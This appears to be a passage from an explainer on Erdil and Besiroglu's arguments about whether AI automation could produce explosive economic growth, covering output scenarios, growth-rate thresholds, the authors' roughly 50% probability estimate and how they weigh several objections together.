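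Even if people always had to do the last tenth of tasks, output could rise a hundredfold in this example. If they had to do a quarter of tasks and σ were one third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output could rise eightfold. Growth would average 30% a year only if that eightfold rise happened within eight years, so the speed of automation would still matter. If displaced workers couldn't do the remaining jobs, output in the first example could rise only tenfold.

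Growth can be much faster than normal without being explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, don't count a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years as explosive, though it works out to about 12% a year, several times the historical rate.

### Why they remain uncertain

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low but also warn against high confidence. Their models extrapolate economic relationships far beyond observed conditions, and several objections are credible, though none is decisive.

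Nine weak objections can also add up to a strong one. If each had an independent 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would is 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is lower because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of very capable AIs are good at getting around one bottleneck, they will probably be good at getting around others. If they are less useful than the models assume, automation would be less profitable, investment would be slower, and governments would give up less by restricting automation.
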